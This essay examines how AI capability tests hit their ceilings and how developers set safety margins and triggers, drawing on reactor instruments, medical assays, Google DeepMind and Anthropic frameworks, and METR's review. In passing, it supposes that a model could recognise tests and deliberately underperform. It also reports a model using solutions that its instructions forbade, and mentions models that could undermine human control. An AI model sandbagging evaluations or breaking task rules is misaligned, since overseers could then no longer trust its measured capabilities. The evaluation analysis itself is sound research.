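During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the plant's computer left out the most important temperatures. Cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency supply. Thermometers above the reactor core measured the water or steam leaving it, which was normally about 600°F (315°C). They could measure much higher temperatures, but the computer printed question marks for anything above 700°F (370°C).

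Technicians then measured the voltages from some of the thermometers directly. Several corresponded to more than 2,000°F (1,100°C), but others were implausibly low, and the station manager discounted the whole set. About half the core melted. The question marks meant "above 700°F", which was itself alarming, but they looked like an equipment fault. The NRC's regulations require instruments that cover the ranges expected in accidents as well as in normal operation.

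In some medical tests, the reading falls when the true value is very high. A common type of immunoassay measures a hormone with two antibodies. One holds the hormone to a surface, and the other attaches to the same molecule and carries a label that gives off a signal. Normally, more hormone produces a stronger signal. But if there is far too much hormone and the laboratory adds both antibodies at once, each antibody tends to attach to a different molecule. Most of the label is then not held to the surface, so the laboratory washes it away and the signal drops. Doctors call this the hook effect, after the shape of the curve of signal against hormone level.

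The hook effect can change a patient's treatment. Large pituitary tumours that produce the hormone prolactin often respond to drugs. Other large tumours in the same place raise prolactin only slightly, by pressing on nearby tissue, and usually need surgery. If a prolactin-producing tumour releases so much of the hormone that the test reads only slightly high, a surgeon may mistake it for the second kind and operate unnecessarily. A very large tumour with only a slightly raised prolactin level is therefore a reason to doubt the test.

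The difference between these failures matters for benchmarks because some are harder to notice than others. A perfect score is like the question marks at Three Mile Island, since anyone who knows the test can see that the score has reached its limit. A score of 91% on a test with an effective ceiling of 92% is more like the magnitude of 7.9, because it looks like an ordinary measurement. The hook effect corresponds to a model scoring lower as it becomes more capable, which could happen if it became able to recognise tests and underperformed on them.

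### Extending the range

A reactor's neutron flux, which indicates its power, increases by around ten orders of magnitude between shutdown and full power. No single detector measures that whole range well, so a typical pressurised-water reactor has separate sets for startup, intermediate levels and full power, with overlapping ranges. As power rises, operators check that the next set has begun to respond before they stop relying on the previous one. A developer that wanted the same assurance would have to introduce a harder benchmark while models still scored in the middle of the old one. If it waited until models reached the old benchmark's ceiling, there would be no range of ability over which it could compare the two.

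Laboratories deal with the hook effect by diluting the sample. Suppose a patient's true prolactin level is 20,000 units, but the test reads 150. After a hundredfold dilution the level is 200 units, which the test can measure correctly, and multiplying by 100 gives 20,000. Because this result is so far from 150, the laboratory can tell that the first reading was wrong.

When a sample reads above an instrument's range, a laboratory can dilute it, measure it again and multiply the result by the dilution factor, which it knows exactly. A developer can weaken a model by taking away tools or allowing fewer attempts, which may bring its score below the ceiling. But nobody knows by what factor each restriction reduces the model's ability, so the developer can't multiply the score back up. The weakened score can still help rank models that tied at the top.

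School tests have the same problem. A pupil who gets the maximum score one year cannot show improvement on the next year's test, so the pupil's teacher may appear to have taught nothing. Koedel and Betts (2010) studied how much this distorts "value-added" scores, which rate teachers by their pupils' progress. They imposed artificial ceilings on test results and found that the ratings changed very little over a wide range of ceilings, and changed substantially only when the ceiling was severe, as in minimum-competency exams that many pupils pass easily.

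That result is less reassuring for AI. A teacher's rating averages the progress of many pupils, most of whom usually score below the ceiling, whereas a capability trigger depends on the developer's strongest model, which is the one most likely to be at the ceiling. Programmes for gifted children are a better comparison, because they give harder tests to the pupils at the top. Since the 1970s, American talent searches have given 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an admissions test for university applicants. Children who tied near the maximum on a test for their own age often get very different SAT scores.

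### Where the analogy with AI tests fails

Guard bands depend on a well-defined quantity. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) applies to a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value, such as the amount of mercury in a sample. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack combines many skills, and its performance depends on its tools, its instructions and the person using it. Two careful laboratories could therefore report very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

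Metrologists can also check their instruments against known quantities, whereas AI developers have no comparable reference for a capability threshold. In one of OIML's examples, a laboratory that tests for the steroid nandrolone adds a known amount, close to the permitted level of 2.00 micrograms per litre, to ten clean samples. The results have a standard deviation of 0.20, from which it calculates that a reading must reach 2.37 before the laboratory can be 95% sure that a sample exceeds the limit.

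Without such a reference, developers can estimate the random error from the number of questions, but not the error from weak elicitation, leaked answers or a test that leaves out an important skill. OIML's method assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. If a model scores 15 points too low because testers gave it poor tools, adding a thousand questions will reduce the random error but not the 15-point error.

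The nuclear rules fit this situation better because they cover cases with too little data. A developer could likewise choose a documented worst-case figure for each source of error and add up the figures for errors that push scores in the same direction. These figures would be hard to justify, however. An engineer can base a worst case on the physics of a sensor and years of calibration records, but a new elicitation method may raise a model's score by more than anyone expected.

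The tsunami rule also has limited application. A worst-case warning lasts about 15 minutes before better data replace it, so a false alarm is fairly short. An AI developer that assumes the worst may have to keep costly safeguards in place for months while researchers build a harder test. Measurement standards do not settle whether that is worthwhile. *Statistical methods*, an international standard for checking whether something meets a numerical requirement, gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

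Reactor pressure and earthquakes don't change in response to being measured, whereas a model that recognises a test might deliberately score low. A closer comparison is a driver who spots the police radar and slows down. The radar then measures the lower speed accurately. The police can calculate a margin for the radar's error, but they can't use it to work out how fast the driver was going before.

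## The case for setting the trigger well below the ceiling

A guard band covers the error in a single reading. A trigger for an AI model also has to allow for the improvements developers make between tests and the months they may need to build safeguards. Supporters of a low trigger want it to fire while the test can still measure the model and the developer still has time to prepare. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

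A trigger set near the ceiling also requires a much larger test, because each task in the logistic model provides less information there. To match the precision of 40 equally hard tasks at a score of 67%, a developer would need about 100 tasks at 90% and about 450 at 98%.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has planned for a margin since its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which called its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. For each level, the company would design "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass if it might reach that level before the next round of tests. It aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A "safety buffer" would cover the gap between rounds. If a model passed before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment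 or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

The two intervals cover different kinds of growth. A larger training run increases effective compute, while better fine-tuning can improve an existing model. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take about nine months, so the fine-tuning rule would require a test much sooner.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced the term "alert threshold" for the pass mark. The company could now move the threshold, or test more often, if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. However, it dropped the fixed testing intervals and said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Once a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and help draw up a response plan. The plan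 "may" put deployment or development on hold if the available safeguards are not good enough. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may only add more tests.

By November 2025, the company was running its early warning tests for the first external release of each new frontier model. It repeated them for later versions only if those versions had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The buffer therefore has to cover the time between major releases, which varies.

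Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), published on 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post updated the same day, that these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes them from alert thresholds, which are warnings that a model may be approaching a critical level. A Tracked Capability Level is a separate, lower capability threshold for harm that is "significant" but not "severe", and a model that reaches it needs its own risk assessment and proportionate safeguards.

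The company added one such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models that might be stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. It added none for cyberattacks, where its models had already set off alerts. The GovAI commentator considers the new levels good practice but criticises the framework for not explaining how "significant" harm from such weapons differs from "severe" harm. Without this, outsiders can't tell how much warning the lower level gives.

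### The Gemini alerts

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the cyber alert threshold, as did Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Each time, the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level, at which a model would help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

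The test behind the November alert has 50 challenges, and the company focused on the 12 hardest, which challenge experienced security professionals. One type of task is to write code that exploits a known vulnerability. The scoring was generous, which suits a test meant to rule a capability out. The testers gave each model between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of those through unintended shortcuts, but the company counted them because experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

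With 11 of 12 challenges solved, the test could hardly measure further progress. Google DeepMind had expected this and had already worked with an outside firm on 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, which the company took as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

That result leaves some doubt, because a model able to solve 20% of such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top of one set and at the bottom of the other, so its ability lies somewhere between the two, and a count of complete attacks doesn't show where. The number of stages it completed in each attack would help, but the company published only the preliminary total.

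Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a third-party record of the model's documentation, notes that the model's cyber capabilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro but that Google DeepMind still placed it below the critical level. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi complained that the company summarised its safety tests without giving details.

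An alert's lack of detail matters more once the alert is already on. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google DeepMind considers a model below the alert threshold to have an acceptable safety buffer. For a model above it, the alert alone doesn't show how much of the buffer is left. Later alerts on the same test add almost no information, so the harder challenges now have to show how close each new model is to the critical level.

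Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model was at the critical level, but the alert was lifted after later analysis satisfied the company that it was not. In September 2025, the company changed the framework's definition of the critical level. The old definition was significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one was help that would add expected harm at severe scale.

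Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised alert threshold, but Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The model did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, but its score on a test of solving problems in virology experiments did not change significantly. Google DeepMind considers the new threshold better matched to real-world harm, and experts who probed the model for dangerous help found that it mostly saved time. The change may well be an improvement, but the report does not give the old and new alert thresholds as scores, so outsiders can't check whether the company corrected the margin or just reduced it.

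### Working out the margin

A developer can calculate a margin by estimating how much a model's measured ability could fall short of its true ability by the time safeguards are ready. On the logistic scale, the trigger is

trigger = T − (g × t + e + m)

Here T is the ability at the capability threshold, and g is the growth in ability per month. The number of months, t, is the wait for the next test plus the time needed to finish the safeguards. The wait is included because a model that scores just below the trigger today will not set it off until the next test. The gain expected from better elicitation is e, and m is an allowance for measurement error.

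To use the formula, the developer first converts scores into units of ability. If all the tasks are equally hard and the discrimination parameter is 1, a score of P corresponds to an ability of ln(P/(1 − P)) relative to the tasks' difficulty. A score of 50% corresponds to 0 units, and 90% to 2.20.

Suppose a model at the capability threshold would score 90%. The developer tests every month and needs two more months to prepare safeguards, so t is 3. If ability grows by 0.25 units a month, growth accounts for 0.75 units of the margin. Better elicitation may add 0.4 units. Measurement error adds 0.33 units, about one standard error on a 40-task test in this range. The total margin is 1.48 units, which puts the trigger at 0.72 units, or a score of about 67%.

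The table shows how the trigger moves when one assumption changes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change to the example | Margin in units | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 67% |
| Ability grows twice as fast | 2.23 | 49% |
| Tests take place every three months | 1.98 | 55% |
| Allowance of two standard errors | 1.81 | 60% |
| Development stops when the trigger fires | 0.98 | 77% |

A developer that intends to keep training while it prepares safeguards needs a lower trigger than one that is willing to stop, because its model can improve in the meantime.

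The least certain input is the 90% score assumed for a model at the capability threshold. If such a model would really score only 80%, the trigger should be at 48%. A ten-point error in the assumed score moves the trigger slightly more than doubling the growth rate does.

Developers also can't copy a margin in percentage points from one test to another. If a dangerous model would score 98%, the same 1.48 units put the trigger at 92%, only six points lower. The test is already imprecise there, so a harder test would be better. Developers also have to adjust the trigger for broken tasks. If the scoring software rejects every solution to 5% of the tasks, the 67% trigger has to come down to 64%. A trigger left at 67% would fire more than two weeks late at the original growth rate.

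### Triggers at the bottom of a hard test

A developer can also use a test so hard that current models always fail it, and act the first time one succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a common minimum for all developers. The proposed test, TLO, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The number of runs is set in advance. The harness, which is the software that runs the model during the test, is also fixed, as is the budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

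Anterola and colleagues chose the first success over a set completion rate, such as 5%, because companies could dispute any particular rate. They also regard it as a real change in capability, since no model before 2026 had completed the attack. Their figures include these four models:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
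| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, even though its Mythos Preview completed the attack more often than GPT-5.5. The proposed rule would have required both companies to act.

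The paper's trigger fires only when a lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. This is meant to keep one lucky run from setting it off, but it doesn't, because any success puts the bound above zero. One success in ten gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. If the bound had to exceed 2%, a model would need two successes in ten.

Missing a capable model is a bigger danger. A model that completes the attack in 5% of its runs has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row, and a developer would need 59 runs to reduce the chance of seeing only failures to 5%. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate as below 5%, but ten straight failures rule out only rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

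Models also complete more of the attack when they have a larger token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A fixed budget makes companies' results comparable, but attackers aren't bound by it. A first-success trigger therefore still needs an allowance for elicitation, which the developer can provide by testing with more tokens than it expects attackers to use.

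A model can also go quickly from almost never completing a long chain of steps to completing it often. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently 90% of the time, a model completes 3% of its attacks. At 98% per step, it completes 52%. Anthropic's February release completed no attacks in ten attempts and its April release completed six in ten, so the first success came with little warning. The average number of steps completed had risen more steadily, and a trigger set at an average of 16 steps would have fired in February. But GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same average number of steps and very different numbers of full attacks, so a developer should track both measures.

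Whether the first success comes early enough depends on how much harder a real attack is than the simulation. Anterola and colleagues treat the first success as the lowest of several triggers, the highest of which concerns autonomous attacks on well-defended targets. Nobody has measured the distance between those two levels, which is the safety margin.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a middle option between relying on a model's first success and relying on its overall score. Irregular sorts tasks by difficulty and finds the level at which the model's success rate drops to a figure chosen in advance, such as 10%. A developer can then set the trigger at a difficulty level instead of a score. The trigger keeps working as long as the test includes tasks that the model usually fails, and the developer can add harder levels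 without changing the rule.

### Triggers based on other developers' models

A developer whose models are behind the frontier has an advantage, because it can compare them with stronger models that others have already tested and released. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, the developer uses benchmarks that are cheap to run and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. If a model reaches any of these thresholds, or a similar one for general ability, the developer must begin more intensive tests for dangerous capabilities.

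METR leaves the threshold scores blank but provides figures for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scores 33% and GPT-4o scores 20%. A threshold of 15%, for example, would be below all three scores and far below the ceiling.

Once its models pass the first set of thresholds, the developer repeats its full tests each time effective compute quadruples, and at least every six months. Before a larger training run, it must also argue that the resulting model won't cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. This advance check matters for the margin because one training run can produce more growth than a company expected over several months.

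METR also recommends that companies publish two sets of scores. The first, "early warning thresholds", are scores below which the company is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The second, "hazardous capability indicators", are its best estimates of how a model with that capability would score. With both, anyone could calculate the safety margin.

### Unstated margins, sudden jumps and early alarms

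Few companies publish enough to calculate a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates twelve companies, of which eight scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds and seven scored 10% or less for their commitments on how often to test. Without a testing interval, nobody outside the company can work out how much growth the margin has to cover. Anthropic received full marks for specifying its intervals in both time and compute, though it has since replaced that policy. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

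A numerical threshold doesn't guarantee a margin either. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could confirm this only after the acceleration had lasted for months. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for AI that has already been used to accelerate AI development, so it uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, as an earlier indicator. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score on RE-Bench was "substantially below" the alert threshold.

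Supporters of early triggers can answer that missing numbers are a fault in how companies apply the idea, and that version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework showed that a company could at least publish its testing intervals. The law gives companies mixed incentives to publish such numbers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to allow a safety margin and to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But California's SB-53 fines developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. A developer may prefer to promise an "adequate" buffer, because a regulator could more easily show that it had broken a numerical promise.

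Sudden jumps are a more serious problem for the method. Gemini's rise from 6 to 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges amounts to 2.4 units on the logistic scale if the challenges were equally hard, which is more than the 1.48-unit margin in the worked example. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1.2 units, and some of the increase may reflect a different number of attempts. Still, a developer that based its margin on average monthly growth could set it too small for a jump of this size.

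The developer could instead plan for the largest jump it has seen. Using 2.4 units instead of the growth allowance in the worked example would lower the trigger from 67% to 28%. At the usual growth rate, it would fire about a year before the model reached the capability threshold. Testing intermediate versions during training is a less burdensome protection, because it divides one large jump into several smaller ones. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development. Version 2.0's adjustable alert threshold also helps if growth speeds up gradually, but the company can't adjust it for a jump it has not yet seen.

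A low trigger will also fire for many models that turn out not to be dangerous. How much this matters depends on what the developer must do next. If an alert leads only to closer testing, as it can under Google DeepMind's framework, an early one adds fairly little work. If it requires full safeguards, the developer may have to maintain them for a year before they are necessary.

Staff may start to treat alerts that lead only to more testing as routine after several models in a row have set one off and been cleared. Such an alert is also useful only if the next test is ready. Google DeepMind had its 13 harder challenges ready when Gemini 3 Pro reached the top of the old set. A company without them would have had to decide on safeguards without knowing how close the model was to the critical level.

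## After a test is maxed out: presuming the threshold crossed or relying on judgement

If a model maxes out a test and the developer has no harder one ready, the developer has to decide on safeguards another way. It can presume that the model has the dangerous capability until there is good evidence that it doesn't, or it can set the test aside and ask informed people to weigh the other evidence. Companies have tried both approaches, and Anthropic has combined them for a single model.

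### Precautionary safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy required for a model past the CBRN-3 threshold. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI has used its "High" rating in a similar way. In July 2025, as a precaution, it rated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for a user, High for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the same rating for cyber risks. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, and in September it rated the model Critical.

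A presumption reverses the burden of proof, so a developer adds safeguards unless it has evidence of safety, instead of waiting for evidence of danger. A test at its ceiling can't supply evidence of safety. Japan's "Huge" tsunami warnings rest on a similar presumption, which lasts 15 minutes. A presumption about AI can last much longer, because a company that can't rule out a capability in one model will usually find it harder to do so in the next. Anthropic was still using ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. Google DeepMind lifted its alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but only after further analysis.

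A company that presumes a threshold has been crossed also needs safeguards to apply. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the higher of its two AI research thresholds, AI R&D-5, required a stricter security standard, but the company had not yet worked out the other protections in detail. If it had presumed that a model was past AI R&D-5, its staff would have had little guidance beyond how to protect the model from theft.

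### The research tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

For AI research, Anthropic relied on judgement. Its lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the model's results on six machine-learning tasks and a separate set of scaled-down research projects. Anthropic had intended all of these tests to show when a model was below AI R&D-4.

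| Task | Pass mark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human effort the mark represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program (a "kernel") | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 with experimental software | Under 8 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| Improve a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot's controller | 12 | 21.0 and 22.0 on two versions | 4 hours |
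| Forecasting, medium difficulty (lower is better) | 5.8 | 5.76 | 8 hours |
| Forecasting, hard (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 | Not stated |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% | 40 hours |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 | Not stated |

Anthropic ran each test 30 times and mostly reported the best result. This is generous, since a model with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt would have a 96% chance of passing at least once in 30. But luck doesn't explain most of the passes, because the model's average score also beat the pass mark on the kernel and text-based tasks, as did its median score on the robot task. Its result on medium-difficulty forecasting is less convincing, because only one attempt passed.

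Some of the kernel scores may also be too high because, in two parts of a kernel test, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly forbade. But Anthropic's usual scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, clearly limited the model's performance. An experimental scaffold more than doubled the best speedup, to 427 times. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-times speedup.

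Anthropic had set a cautious mark of 0.6 on the research projects. It could confidently rule out AI R&D-4 for models that scored below the mark, and it planned to look more closely at any that scored above it. Opus 4.6 was only slightly above, at 0.612, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604.

Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated most of its automated tests, which "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out this level of autonomy, and planned to discontinue the six machine-learning tasks. Dropping all six seems too sweeping. Anthropic's summary of them mentions only forecasting as an exception, but the model was far short of the mark on the complex compiler cases. A test with a third of its cases unsolved can still measure progress, so Anthropic could have kept the compiler task and dropped the easier ones.

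Opus 4.6 fell slightly short on an older test, however. It solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, and the pass mark was 22.5. Anthropic used this test for its software engineering checkpoint, and under its 2025 policy a model that hadn't reached the checkpoint hadn't reached AI R&D-4 either. Anthropic could have cited the result to rule the capability out, but it sensibly didn't. Some SWE-bench Verified tasks reject working solutions, so the highest achievable score may be well below 45, even though Anthropic used only problems it considered valid. Opus 4.5 had also scored about the same on this test, although Opus 4.6 did better on most of the research tasks.

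### A survey of 16 employees

After setting the tests aside, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50% likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

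Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given answers elsewhere that seemed inconsistent with that response, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported a final result of 0 out of 16.

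The follow-up made a large difference. If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, five positive answers would be consistent with 14% to 56% of all technical staff holding that view (95% Wilson interval). With no positive answers, the upper bound falls to 19%. Anthropic had not set a pass mark in advance. It says only that it would broadly expect many positive answers, across most or all parts of the company, for a model that had reached AI R&D-4.

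Survey respondents also estimated that the model raised people's productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for an entry-level researcher's work, and some had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with help. But they found that it struggled to revise its plans, lost track of context in large codebases and missed simple solutions.

Anthropic's review of how its staff used Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion more directly. Anthropic found that the model had failed a significant number of real research tasks that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. Full automation requires a model to do those tasks, so each failure is evidence that Opus 4.6 has not reached it. Anthropic could have strengthened its case by describing some of the tasks.

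Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought that models in the near future would probably be able to cross the threshold. It therefore accepted most of the policy's requirements for models that cross it, which were ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case identifying the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every more capable frontier model, so that its compliance would not depend on subjective assessments of capability.

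### Biology and cyberattacks

Some of Anthropic's biology tests also became too easy for Opus 4.6. It was the company's first model to pass the lower marks on all six short computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis. For CBRN-4, Anthropic relied on expert testers and uplift trials. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

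This trial still had room to measure progress, since a model that gave better help could bring the errors down towards zero. In earlier rounds, fewer than 4.5 errors would have been an important warning, but Anthropic had since lowered that threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. The result of 6.6 errors was above both thresholds, but a model whose users averaged three errors would have crossed only the old one. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because the groups had four days with Opus 4.5 (5.6 errors) and only three with Opus 4.6.

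Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks that it could presume Opus 4.6 had crossed. The model solved almost all the challenges on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress. It added safeguards against misuse, including faster detection, though its policy did not require them.

### METR's review

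METR examined the survey as part of a wider review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with that conclusion but finds that Anthropic's evidence is not enough to support it. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests of Opus 4.6, and also by months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

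The most serious flaw in the survey was the set of answers it offered. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would still have recorded 0 out of 16. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

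METR also thought the wording could influence the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so the corrections could only lower the count. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

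Anthropic also made a mistake in the count. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no". The correct count was 15 people who thought the chance was below 50% and one who did not say. The error led METR (2026) to publish two versions of its review on 8 May. The original criticises the miscount, while the updated version drops the point because METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

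METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. In its earlier experiments with software developers, surveys about this effect rarely produced well-calibrated answers. METR is especially sceptical that staff who haven't used a model much can estimate the best performance someone could eventually get from it. Anthropic included ordinary users in its survey because keen users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but ordinary users may not know what the model can do.

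METR's broadest criticism, which applies even to a perfect survey, is that a model could greatly accelerate AI development without fully replacing any researcher. Progress could speed up enormously if the model did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, although the danger it feared was much faster progress.

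### Measuring acceleration

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August records that the company had revised its research threshold to consider acceleration too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives three grounds for deciding that the model was below the threshold. Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research, but still far from substituting for the company's scientists and engineers. Internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. External testing was consistent with both findings.

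A measure of the pace of development has no maximum score, which is an improvement on the old tests. But like OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, it gives a late warning, because the acceleration has to be sustained before it counts.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in July, when it described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research. Comparing each model with its predecessor also has a weakness, because small differences add up even if each comparison is sound. On the logistic scale, five releases that are each 0.3 units better than the last produce a total gain of 1.5 units, which exceeds the safety margin of 1.48 in the earlier worked example. A company that uses such comparisons needs to measure its latest model against a fixed baseline every few releases.

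Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, came much closer to the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the company's view that the model does not double the pace of its AI research. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that the result was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model. He also cites a METR report from a few days earlier, which estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

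Presumption and judgement lead to different decisions here. The best estimate is that acceleration was probably below 2. To rule out a doubling, however, a company would need the top of the interval to be below 2, which would require an estimate of about 1.65 or lower with the same relative uncertainty. Mowshowitz therefore argues that Anthropic must treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached the threshold.

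One day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It did so in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. The policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It said that current models had not provided the evidence, but Mowshowitz thinks they had.

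A threshold based on expectations has a built-in safety margin, because the company can act before the acceleration shows up in its measurements. But Anthropic admitted in the same document that it had identified significant accelerations only after they happened, and that this might happen again.

### Should a model that aces every test be presumed dangerous?

Mowshowitz had objected to Anthropic's approach in February. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he thought it was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that the process behind the decision was "breaking down". He argues that if a model aces every test for a property, the developer should presume that the model has it. Otherwise, the developer can declare each test inadequate as soon as a model passes it, and no result will ever count as a warning.

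Whether a maxed-out test justifies inferring that a model has crossed the threshold depends on how often harmless models also pass. Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance its model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time. If harmless models pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance of danger to 52%. If they pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it to only 11%.

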